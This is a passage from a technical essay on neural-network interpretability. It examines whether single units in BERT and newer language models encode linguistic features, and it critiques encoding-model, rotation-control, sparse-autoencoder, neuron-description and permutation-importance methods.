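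Even that comparison needs care because the two models predict different things. A unit's R² measures how well the nine features explain that unit, not how much of a feature's effect on the layer passes through it. A unit could have an R² of 0.9 but vary so little that it contributes almost nothing to the distances between sentences.

### The best subset of units

Jalouzot and colleagues also looked for the set of units that their model fits best. They ranked the units of each layer by their individual R², then fitted a joint model to the top unit, the top two, the top three and so on up to all 768. The fit peaked at between 10 and 100 units, depending on the layer. At the peak, the joint fit was better than the fit for any individual unit in the layer, including the outliers.

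They present this as evidence that joint models are better than per-unit ones, but the procedure nearly guarantees the result. The top unit alone is one of the 768 candidates, so the best candidate can't score lower than the best unit if both use the same data splits. The more informative result is that the score peaked at tens of units instead of one. The peak score is also somewhat inflated, because they used the same scores to rank the units, choose the set size and report the result. Choosing the set on some sentences and scoring it on others would remove this bias.

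The peak also doesn't mean that 10 to 100 units hold all the information about the nine features. Adding a unit changes the distances to be predicted. A unit that responds weakly to tense and strongly to something unlabelled adds information about tense but lowers R², because the nine features don't explain most of what it adds to the distances.

A decoder avoids this problem because its target stays the same whichever units it uses. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) searched for small sets of units from which a decoder could recover grammatical properties of words in 36 languages. They used a multilingual version of BERT, among other models, and modeled the activations for each value of a property as a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance, so the decoder could use correlations between units and benefit from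 units that only help to cancel shared noise. On average, 35 of the 768 units were enough to recover a reasonable amount of the information, and further units added less and less.

The figure of 35 is weaker evidence for concentration than it sounds. The 35 largest coefficients of a randomly oriented feature direction hold about 26% of its squared length. With the squared signal-to-noise ratio of 30 from the earlier example, a decoder using only those 35 units would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the whole layer. The result for English tense is stronger evidence. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two units that largely separate past from present, while the two best units of a random direction with the same signal-to-noise ratio would misclassify about a third of words.

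### What a gap between unit and layer can mean

A feature spread over many units produces a gap between the unit scores and the layer score, but the gap can also have other causes. For example, the distance model ignores the direction in which features change, which lowers its score for units that mix features.

Suppose a noiseless unit responds equally strongly to m independent features, each of which splits the sentences in half. With many sentences for every combination of features, the distance model's R² for this unit is

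1/(2m − 1)

which is 1 for one feature, 0.33 for two, 0.20 for three and 0.06 for all nine. (The earlier pair of mixed units scored only 1/7 because each combination occurred once, so no pair of sentences had the same features.)

Noise lowers the score as well. The table compares some invented units, with normally distributed noise and a distance model that includes a constant.

| Unit | R² of ordinary regression | R² of distance model |
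|---|---|---|
| One feature, no noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three features equally, no noise | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| One feature, moderate noise | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| One feature, heavy noise | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The second and third units have the same distance score, but one mixes three features and the other combines a single feature with noise. A layer of 768 units of either kind would score 0.995, if the signs of the coefficients vary at random in the three-feature units and the noise is independent in the one-feature units. The gap between unit and layer is therefore the same for both layers, yet only the layer of three-feature units is distributed in Hinton and colleagues' sense. The other layer is redundant because it repeats the same one-feature signal 768 times.

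Jalouzot and colleagues mention redundancy in their conclusion as a possibility distinct from local and distributed coding. They can't identify it by comparing scores, though ordinary regressions could help. A unit with a high ordinary R² and a low distance R² must be mixing features (or interactions of features), whereas one with low scores on both is mostly responding to things that nobody labelled.

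Pooling can produce a large gap even when each unit is barely explained. Suppose the distance model has an R² of 0.01 for every unit in the layer, the predictable part of the squared distances is the same in each, and the rest is independent. Adding up 768 units multiplies the variance of the predictable part by 768² and the variance of the rest by only 768. The R² of the layer is then

(768² × 0.01) / (768² × 0.01 + 768 × 0.99) ≈ 0.89

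The layer model could explain 89% of the variance when each unit model explains 1%, even if the pattern across units contains no information beyond what is in the individual units. An ordinary regression on such a unit could have an R² of 0.14, as in the last row of the table.

This extreme case can't fully explain the BERT results. If the units were identical, the score would keep rising as units were added, from 0.09 for 10 units to 0.50 for 100 and 0.89 for all units. In BERT, the score peaked at 10 to 100 units and then fell, so the units must differ a lot in how well the labelled features explain them.

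Assuming independent residuals is also optimistic, because many units may respond to the same unlabelled property, such as which verb a sentence contains. If the residuals of every pair of units had a correlation of 0.1, the layer's R² would be 0.09 instead of 0.89. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the residual correlations, which Jalouzot and colleagues don't report.

The distance score favours selective units, which partly explains why Jalouzot and colleagues find that the outlier units tend to be selective. Units that carry just as much information about the features, but in a mixed form, would score near the median.

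### Units that vary far more than the rest

Euclidean distance also complicates the layer scores, because it gives the most influence to the units that vary most. For example, a layer might have one unit with a standard deviation of 20 and 767 units with a standard deviation of 1, all independent. The first unit would supply about a third of the average squared distance but over 99% of the variation in squared distance from pair to pair, so a joint model of the layer would in effect model only that unit.

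Real language models can come close to this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the similarity of 500,000 random pairs of words and word fragments from Wikipedia in four models, including BERT. They then removed the unit that contributed most to cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed from the remaining 767 units explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. No unit was this dominant in earlier layers. Euclidean distances led to similar conclusions.

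It is unclear whether this affects the comparison on BERT, since every vector in it comes from the start marker. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies two outlying units, 308 and 381, in the version of BERT that the 2025 study used. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) links BERT's outlier to the start marker and suggests that it helps the network distinguish the first position from all others. Because the distances depend only on differences between vectors, an outlying unit would have no effect if its value at the marker were the same in every sentence, but would dominate the distances if that value varied widely.

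If such a unit exists and the nine features explain it poorly, it could be another reason for the peak at 10 to 100 units. The units are ranked by R², so this one would enter late and lower the fit.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising the units, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, corrects the problem. Jalouzot and colleagues do not report doing this. They rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1, but this does not change the units' relative influence. Rerunning the comparison with standardised units would take little work, because the study's public code, Jalouzot's *Metric Learning Encoding Models (MLEMs)*, passes the choice of distance to the software library scikit-learn, which offers a standardised Euclidean distance. However, standardising gives units that hardly vary as much influence as the others, so it would be useful to see results with and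 without it.

### Groups of units with the same main feature

An overall R² doesn't show which features a unit responds to, so Jalouzot and colleagues computed the importance of all nine features for every unit and divided each unit's importances by its R². Within each layer, they grouped units with similar importances using K-means, an algorithm that assigns each unit to the cluster with the nearest average.

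Layer 5 produced the clearest result. In the 2024 version, it has five clusters. In four of them, one feature is at least ten times as important as any other. These dominant features are question or statement, subject type, subject animacy and tense. The fifth cluster is a catch-all. The authors call this disentanglement, meaning that separate units respond to separate features, and point out that BERT was not explicitly trained for it.

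The 2025 conference version by Jalouzot and colleagues shows six clusters for the same layer and sentences, and no catch-all.

| Main feature | Units counted | Units in cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | 258 | 258 |
| Tense | 130 | 136 |
| Subject type | 99 | 127 |
| Verb frequency | 71 | 126 |
| Subject animacy | 95 | 101 |
| Subject gender | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 664 | 768 |

The paper doesn't say how it counted the 664 units. It describes most units in each cluster as selective for one dominant feature, so the 664 are presumably the units whose dominant feature matches their cluster's. If a unit only had to share its most important feature with its cluster, a high total is unsurprising, because every unit has a most important feature and K-means groups units with similar profiles. The total would be more impressive under a stricter rule, such as a minimum ratio between the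 importance of a unit's first and second features.

The two versions differ on the layers other than layer 5. In the 2024 version, layers 1 to 3 each have one cluster for question or statement and one for subject type, and layer 4 adds one for animacy. Layers 6 to 12 each have one cluster for question or statement and a catch-all, and that version concludes that the later layers show no disentanglement with respect to these features. The 2025 abstract reports specialised groups in all layers, but the paper presents results only for layer 5. The change in method may explain the difference, because the 2025 version measures importance by the loss of rank correlation instead of the loss of R². For the other layers, the 2024 account is better supported until someone publishes the newer clusters.

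The clusters partly agree with the joint models. In the layer models, the importance of tense peaks at layer 5, the only layer with a tense cluster in 2024. Subject person, however, becomes significant in the layer models from layer 7 on, but no layer has a cluster that specialises in it. This makes it the best candidate in the study for a feature that the joint model detects and the unit profiles don't. Subject person could be spread thinly over many units, or a few units that carry it could be in the catch-all clusters.

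### How selective the selective units are

Dividing by R² makes the profiles comparable, but it hides how much of each unit the features explain. For example, a unit with an R² of 0.60 and a tense importance of 1.20 and a unit with an R² of 0.01 and a tense importance of 0.02 both have a tense importance of 2 after the division. (An importance can exceed R² because shuffled labels can make predictions worse than guessing the mean.) Yet the first unit responds mainly to tense, while the second responds mainly to something outside the list of features, and tense accounts for most of the 1% that the model explains.

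Dividing by a small R² also magnifies errors. With an R² of 0.01, an error of 0.005 in an importance becomes 0.5 in the profile. On held-out data, R² can be slightly negative, which would reverse the sign of the profile. Jalouzot and colleagues plot each unit's R² beside its profile, so readers can see which units are poorly explained, but the count of 664 doesn't take R² into account.

Importance exaggerates how selective a unit is. For independent, balanced features, the weight of a feature in a unit's distance model is its squared coefficient, and shuffling the feature reduces the model's fit in proportion to the square of that weight. Importance therefore grows with the fourth power of the coefficient. A feature whose coefficient is only about 1.8 times another's is ten times as important, yet most people wouldn't call a unit with coefficients of 1.8 and 1.0 selective.

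This makes it easy for apparent specialists to arise by chance. Suppose the direction for question or statement is three times as long as the direction for tense, and both are oriented at random relative to the units. Tense would still have the larger coefficient in about 20% of units, and it would be at least ten times as important as question or statement in about 12%. The tense cluster in the 2025 version has 136 units, or 18% of the layer. The similarity between these percentages doesn't prove that the cluster arose by chance, because the true ratio of lengths may be quite different and the other seven features complicate the comparison. But the example does show that a cluster of this size can arise without any alignment between features and units.

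The method for choosing the number of clusters can't show that a layer has no clusters either. Jalouzot and colleagues used the silhouette method, which compares each unit's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. Because this comparison needs a second cluster, the method always divides a layer into at least two.

### Controls the comparison lacks

The simplest addition would be an ordinary regression for each unit. Each regression needs only ten coefficients, nine for the features and one for the intercept, and a computer could fit all 9,216 in seconds. If the typical unit in the middle layers had a high ordinary R², its low distance score would come from mixing features, and the case for a distributed code would be much stronger. The regressions would also show whether subject person has small coefficients in hundreds of units or large ones in a few.

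Claims about specialised units also need a comparison with random axes. A researcher would rotate each layer's activation vectors at random, refit the unit models, and repeat the ranking and clustering. The specialisation would be a product of the method if the rotated axes produced as many outliers and equally clean clusters, whereas far fewer would mean that BERT's own units are special. De Varda and colleagues ran this kind of control on 12 newer language models. For BERT, it would be best to standardise the units first, because a rotation spreads any unit with extreme variance over all the new axes, which could by itself lower their scores.

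Jalouzot and colleagues ran the layer models on an untrained BERT and on 25 copies trained from different random starting points, and found that the copies ranked the main features in the same order. They could have also clustered the units in these networks, but they report no clusters for any of them. Clusters in the untrained network would show how much apparent specialisation arises without learning, and clusters in the 25 copies would show whether a group of tense units forms in layer 5 every time.

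## Do single units in newer language models carry meaning of their own?

In the vector that each layer of a language model passes to the next, single units match linguistic features slightly better than random directions do, but much worse than the best directions. The evidence that single units carry meaning is stronger inside MLP blocks, where many neurons seem to have a recognisable function, at least when they are strongly active.

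### One dimension at a time

The simplest approach is to score every unit for every property and see which units score highest. Karwa and Singh (2025) did this for BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*. They had Google's Gemini write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each property, such as "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly" for tense. They averaged the last layer's vectors over the words of each sentence.

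Each unit's score combines three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first, which gets a weight of 0.6, tests whether the unit shifts consistently within pairs. The other two, which get 0.2 each, are the unit's weight in a classifier and how much its value reveals about which sentence of the pair it came from. In BERT, 13 units scored at least 0.8 for negation, and more than 20 did for polarity ("She passed the exam" against "She failed the exam"). No unit shifted significantly for synonyms or for unrelated sentences.

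The contrast between negation and synonymy is largely a result of the experimental design. Negation pairs always go from the plain sentence to the negated one, so a unit can shift in the same direction every time. Synonym pairs such as "The music was calming" and "The music was soothing" have no natural order, so there would be no consistent shift however well the network encoded the sentences' meaning.

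The scores are also hard to compare across properties. The best unit for synonyms scored 0.875, which requires a high score on the shift test, even though that test gave no significant results. Karwa and Singh therefore seem to have rescaled the measures within each property, so that the unit closest to significance gets nearly the maximum score even when no unit is significant.

Karwa and Singh gave a classifier the top-ranked units in BERT, adding units until it reached 95% of the accuracy it had with the whole layer. Its 93% accuracy at telling negated sentences from plain ones therefore mostly reflects the whole layer. With 1,000 pairs per property, many random mixtures of units would also shift significantly, so the ranking needs the same rotated-axes control as the BERT clusters.

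### Random rotations of twelve models

De Varda and colleagues ran this control on 12 models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba. The largest has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The target of each comparison is a linguistic feature, a unit in another model or a voxel in a brain scan. Using training sentences, the researchers find the unit whose activation correlates most strongly with the target, positively or negatively. They then measure that unit's correlation with the target on held-out sentences. They repeat this procedure with the axes of ten random rotations of the activation space and average the results over the rotations.

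Suppose two units carry the mixtures f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Rotating them by 45° raises the best correlation between any single unit and f₁ from 0.71 to 1. If each unit carries just one feature, the same rotation lowers that correlation from 1 to 0.71. If the native axes were arbitrary, random rotations would not change this correlation on average.

The score after rotation is well above zero because the search still picks the best of hundreds of axes. In a layer of 768 uncorrelated units with equal variance, the best random axis typically has a correlation of about 0.12 with any given direction. This correlation is higher in real layers, where a few directions contain much of the variance.

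To represent a sentence, de Varda and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over the words, leaving out the first position, and also the last if it was punctuation or a special marker. In most of the models, activations at these positions were orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere and inflated the results. Jalouzot and colleagues (2026) used the closing full stop, which is one of these positions, so extreme units may have affected their distances as well as the ones in BERT.

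De Varda and colleagues used 627 sentences to compare the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with each of the other 11 models and with a copy of itself trained from a different random start. In each pair, every unit of one model was a target for the units of the other. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after rotation. The difference of 0.021 is small, but the native axes did better in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia copies had the highest correlation, 0.30, and rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

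The brain comparison used two experiments in which volunteers had read the same sentences in a scanner. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment (17%) and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other (27%). The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. The agreement between repeated scans suggests that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.5.

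The linguistic targets ranged from word endings to ratings of word meaning. The table shows how much rotation lowered the correlation and how well a rotation learned from the labels performed.

| Target | Native minus random | Models with a gain | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
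| Correct category ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings for six senses, such as sight and smell | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Ratings of emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native axes had an advantage on average for all 12 phenomena covered by the grammatical sentences, but it was statistically significant for only eight. The advantage tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural contrasts. Across all the targets and four depths in the models, the average difference was positive in all 32 combinations and significant in 28.

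### The gap to the best rotation

De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they do better than random axes but much worse than the best rotation, which was fitted by gradient descent on the training data and scored on held-out data. The gap between the native axes and the best rotation was smaller for brain responses. When all voxels in the language network were included, the native axes scored about a third of the way from the random axes to the best rotation.

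The gap for linguistic features is partly expected, because the best rotation for one feature puts that feature's direction on an axis. This amounts to a linear probe on the whole layer, so one unit is being compared with a decoder that can use at least 768. De Varda and colleagues also tested a single rotation for all the features, and it did about as well as separate ones. But the features need only 23 directions in total, and even the narrowest models have room for 768 perpendicular ones.

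A researcher who searches a layer's units for one that tracks emotional tone will usually find a better match than among random axes, so the search reveals something real about the network. But most of what the layer encodes about emotional tone is not aligned with any single unit.

A unit can also be privileged in this sense without representing a single feature. The unit 2f₁ + f₂ mixes two features, and has a correlation of 0.89 with f₁ and 0.45 with f₂. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, few random axes would come close to either correlation.

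### Sparser readouts

De Varda and colleagues also asked whether a decoder needs fewer units in the native basis. They fitted ridge regressions to predict each feature from a layer's activations and measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, kurtosis was higher in the native basis than after random rotations.

A random rotation makes almost any list of several hundred weights look like draws from a normal distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of zero. The result therefore means that the native weights have heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the weights average zero, the effective number of units, used earlier for coefficients, is the number of units divided by the sum of 3 and the excess kurtosis. For 768 units, a random direction has an effective number of about 257, and an excess kurtosis of 3 would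 halve that to about 128.

De Varda and colleagues conclude that a model uses a small subset of units to read each feature. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the weights come from the researchers' decoder, and the model's later layers may use the vector differently. Some of the heavily weighted units may also carry no information about the feature and only cancel noise, like unit B in the earlier example. De Varda and colleagues suggest that sparse readouts reduce interference between features, but acknowledge that they did not test this.

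### Growth during training

The advantage of the native axes comes mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, in five sizes and at 29 points in training. Before training, the average difference between native and rotated axes was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end of training, it was 0.014. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens, and the difference was still growing when training ended.

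In the same experiment, comparing distances and comparing units gave different results. At the two largest model sizes, the match between individual units peaked early in training and then fell, while the similarity of the two models' distances rose throughout. An analyst who compared only the distances would have concluded that the models were growing more alike in every respect.

Nobody has established why training favours these axes even though no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate may get its behaviour from MLP neurons. If a few neurons supply most of a coordinate's input, it will respond to much the same things as they do.

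### MLP neurons against learned features

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main alternative to using neurons as the unit of analysis. It is an auxiliary network that expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction can include every unit in the layer, so an SAE pools units as a joint model does, although researchers don't label its features in advance. If SAE features explained a model much better than neurons, that would be strong evidence that analyzing single neurons misses a great deal.

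Arora and colleagues found no such advantage in their study of subject–verb agreement. About 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the neuron circuit was about as small as one built from SAE features. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies a common remedy by adding the reconstruction error back and holding it fixed so that the model's outputs don't change. Neuron circuits don't need this error term, which has no interpretation of its own.

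The result depended on how Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons. Both of their methods multiply the change in a neuron's activation between a singular and a plural sentence by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. The established method, integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity over several points between the two sentences, and it produced neuron circuits somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. A newer method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before computing the sensitivity, and it produced neuron and SAE circuits of about the same size. Some of the apparent advantage of SAE features in earlier work may therefore have come from a poor ranking of neurons.

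Agreement in short template sentences is also an easy case. Arora and colleagues tried harder questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For that question, they traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups are convincing, but the other 234 neurons also contribute to the answer.

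In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked what learned features add beyond neurons. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it approximates what an MLP block does to its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features were few in early layers but made up a substantial share of all activity in late layers, often about half. In late layers of Gemma 3, their share rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

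So in late layers, a method that can combine neurons often ends up with single neurons. Neuron features were also the most reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 32,000 features from different random starts, 94% of the neuron features reappeared, compared with roughly 9% of the others. But by their own counts, about half of the features that recurred in transcoders with a million features were not neuron features, which contradicts their statement that only neuron features recur.

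Neurons do worse on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The neurons' average score was 0.988, where 1 means that the neuron always ranks text with the phrase above text without it. But in the text that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder feature was responding to the phrase in 76% of cases and the neuron in almost none. A neuron can help detect a phrase by responding to one of its words or to its topic, so a high decoding score can mislead. The comparison is the clearest case so far of pooling that finds something single neurons lack.

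Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced an MLP block with only its most active neurons. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, although the transcoder reproduced the block's output more accurately. They take this to mean that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, the result depended on a trained linear map applied to the neurons' combined output, so this isn't quite a test of the neurons alone.

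### Descriptions as encoding models

An automatic neuron description is a sentence, written by a language model, that states what a neuron responds to. It serves as a per-unit encoding model because a second language model, the simulator, uses it to predict the neuron's activation at each word of a passage. The researcher then compares these predictions with the real activations. The description supplies a different feature for each neuron, whereas in the regressions discussed so far the researcher chose the features in advance.

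This difference means that the units no longer share the same predictors, the condition that made joint and separate least-squares fits identical. If a researcher regressed each neuron on its own simulated activation, a joint fit could in principle use correlated errors across neurons to improve the coefficients. The improvement would be small in practice, because text is plentiful and the coefficients would already have hardly any estimation error.

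In 2023, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and test descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2. The results were poor. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that they counted about 1.7% of the neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. Later work produced better descriptions, partly by trying more of them. Each description Arora and colleagues used was the best of 20 candidates, judged by how well a simulator could predict the neuron's activity from it.

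In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

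Random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "names of American states" would score well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because random passages rarely mention any state. The accuracy is also less informative for a neuron that seldom fires. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge mislabels 5% of both the passages that activate it and those that don't, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out will activate the neuron.

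The simulation is a more demanding test. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then substituted simulated activations. This undid 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. Unlike R², the measure gives the most weight to errors that affect the model's output. However, it covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions are less precise when a neuron fires weakly.

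### The dispute over clean neurons

Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, draws a much broader conclusion from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In newer language models, a neuron can be strongly positive for one kind of text and strongly negative for another, in which case it counts as two clean poles.

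The 90% is hard to compare with the 1.7% of 2023 because the model, the tools, the treatment of weak activations and the counting of poles have all changed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when a judge sees only their strongest activations, but clearly harder when the examples come from the whole activation range. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and warns against taking it as precise.

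Much of the estimate also depends on what counts as a single function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". This history makes the combination reasonable, but a regression with separate labels for the letters and the phrase would still find two features in that neuron. A judge who looks for a common theme can often find one, so an audit of this kind needs a baseline, such as the same audit of random mixtures of neurons.

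According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change overall. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because researchers could know when each neuron fires and still understand very little of what the billions of connections between neurons compute.

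Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each word to a few of many separate MLP blocks, and they left intact the one block that processes every word. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule when that block is included.

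inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each word to stay within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job. They do mean that even perfect descriptions of single neurons would leave a very long list to combine for every word.

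Some sceptics of superposition in MLP neurons still expect it elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the vector passed between layers needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, a researcher could reasonably study MLP neurons one at a time but would still need population methods for the vectors between layers. Metric-learning encoding models have been used mostly to describe those vectors.

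## How far can the importance scores be trusted?

An importance score is a good guide to how much a fitted model relies on a feature if the labelled features are nearly uncorrelated. When they are correlated, different importance measures can give the same feature very different scores because they measure different things. Scores from two layers or two networks are also hard to compare if the model fits one much better than the other.

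Researchers prefer importances to raw weights mainly because rescaling a feature changes its weight but not its importance. Jalouzot and colleagues also consider importances less sensitive to correlations between features, but that advantage is doubtful. In a linear model fitted by least squares to features with a variance of 1, shuffling a feature in the data used for the fit raises the squared error, on average, by exactly twice the square of its weight. Any error in the weight therefore also affects the importance, and correlation between features makes those errors larger. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Importances based on rank correlation don't follow this formula, but they too depend on the fitted weights.

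### Two features that nearly coincide

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A unit's activation is the first feature plus noise, so the true coefficients are 1 and 0. The researcher has enough data to estimate both exactly.

Plain shuffling gives each stimulus another stimulus's value of feature 1. The squared difference between two independent values averages 2, so the squared error rises by 2.

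Conditional shuffling keeps the part of feature 1 that feature 2 can predict, which is 0.9 times feature 2, and shuffles only the remainder. The remainder has a variance of 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, so shuffling it raises the squared error by 2 × 0.19, or 0.38.

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling | 2 | 0 | How much does the fitted model rely on this feature? |
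| Conditional shuffling | 0.38 | 0 | How much does it rely on what the other feature can't supply? |
| Refitting without the feature | 0.19 | 0 | How much accuracy would be lost without this label? |
| Using the feature alone | 1 | 0.81 | How much variance can this feature explain by itself? |

The first three rows show increases in squared error, and the last shows a decrease. If the features were uncorrelated, feature 1 would score 2 with either kind of shuffling.

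Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the conditional score as a "more partial" measure of importance. This score suits a researcher who wants to know whether tense matters once sentence length is in the model. The plain score describes the fitted model, but it is computed partly by testing the model on combinations of features that rarely occur in the original stimuli. If the two features are normally distributed, they have opposite signs in about 14% of the original stimuli and in half of the shuffled ones.

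Conditional scores can make an important pair of correlated features look unimportant. If the activation is the sum of both features and the signal has a variance of 3.8, dropping either feature and refitting may reduce the explained variance by only 0.19, because the other feature carries most of the same information. The scores then leave about 90% of the signal's variance unassigned to either feature. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) instead defines importances that should add up to roughly the variance of the signal. This requires a rule for dividing the variance the features share, and the data alone can't determine that rule.

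The gap between plain and conditional scores is somewhat smaller in a distance model. If two binary features each split the sentences in half and have a correlation of 0.9, the differences that the model uses as predictors have a correlation of 0.81. With squared error as the score, the conditional score is then about a third of the plain score, compared with a fifth in the example above.

### Conditional permutation

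Feature 2 scored 0 under plain shuffling only because the weights were exact. If the fit had given weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, shuffling feature 2 would have raised the squared error by 0.018, and weights of 1.1 and −0.1 would have given the same rise. Either error makes the irrelevant feature look useful. Such errors are typical of correlated features, because an error in one weight tends to offset an error in the other.

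Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, prove that enlarging the test set without changing the training set doesn't remove this false importance. A significance test with enough held-out data will therefore count the feature as important. Conditional shuffling gives an importance of exactly 0 for both sets of weights.

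Their procedure has these steps:

1. Fit the main model once.
2. Train a second model, usually a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict feature k from the other features.
3. Split feature k into the forest's prediction and a residual.
4. Shuffle the residuals across the held-out stimuli, add them back to the predictions, and record how much worse the main model does.
5. Repeat the shuffling, average the loss, and divide it by its standard error to get a test statistic.

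For a yes-or-no feature such as tense, adding a shuffled residual can produce a value like 0.3, which no sentence has. Chamma and colleagues propose instead drawing a replacement from stimuli that the forest puts in the same group, which seems better for most linguistic labels.

One paper shows that, with conditional shuffling, an irrelevant feature's importance score goes to zero as the training and test sets grow, and that the statistical test then has the intended rate of false positives. In its benchmarks, a neural network with conditional shuffling was consistently among the most accurate methods. On a large medical dataset, it selected fewer variables than the alternatives.

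However, the method depends on the second model. If the forest in the earlier example learned to predict feature 1 as 0.5 times feature 2 instead of 0.9 times, the score would be 0.70 instead of 0.38. If several features are near-duplicates, they can all score close to zero. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann later argued for scoring variables in groups when the data are high-dimensional.

The significance test also assumes that observations are independent, but pairs of sentences are not. Treating the 135,981 pairs of short sentences in the BERT study as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

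The 2024 version of the BERT study used conditional permutation, which Jalouzot and colleagues called the state of the art for mildly correlated features. One of the study's four datasets still had strong correlations among its 25 features, so the choice of method mattered there. The 2025 conference version by Jalouzot and colleagues describes ordinary random shuffling, as does the 2026 comparison of language models. That is reasonable for the balanced sentences in those studies, but the 2026 comparison also applies ordinary shuffling to a second, unbalanced set of predictors.

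Even when features are uncorrelated, importance scores can make changes look larger than they are. In BERT, the importance of a relative clause's position rises about a thousandfold around layer 5. An importance based on R² grows with the fourth power of the distance by which the feature moves the activations, so a thousandfold rise needs only a 5.6-fold rise in that distance, all else being equal.

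### Back-to-back regression

*Discriminating the Influence of Correlated Factors from Multivariate Observations* (King, Charton and colleagues, 2020) introduced back-to-back regression, a method that separates correlated features and uses all the units at once. The researcher divides the stimuli into two halves. On the first half, they fit a decoder that predicts each feature from the units. On the second half, they fit a regression that predicts the decoder's output for a feature from all the true features together. The feature's score is its coefficient in that regression.

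In the example with two correlated features, suppose the noise is negligible. A decoder for feature 2 seems to work well, although the unit responds only to feature 1. The decoder's output is 0.9 times feature 1, which explains 81% of the variance in feature 2. The second regression attributes this output entirely to feature 1, so feature 2 scores 0, while feature 1 scores 1.

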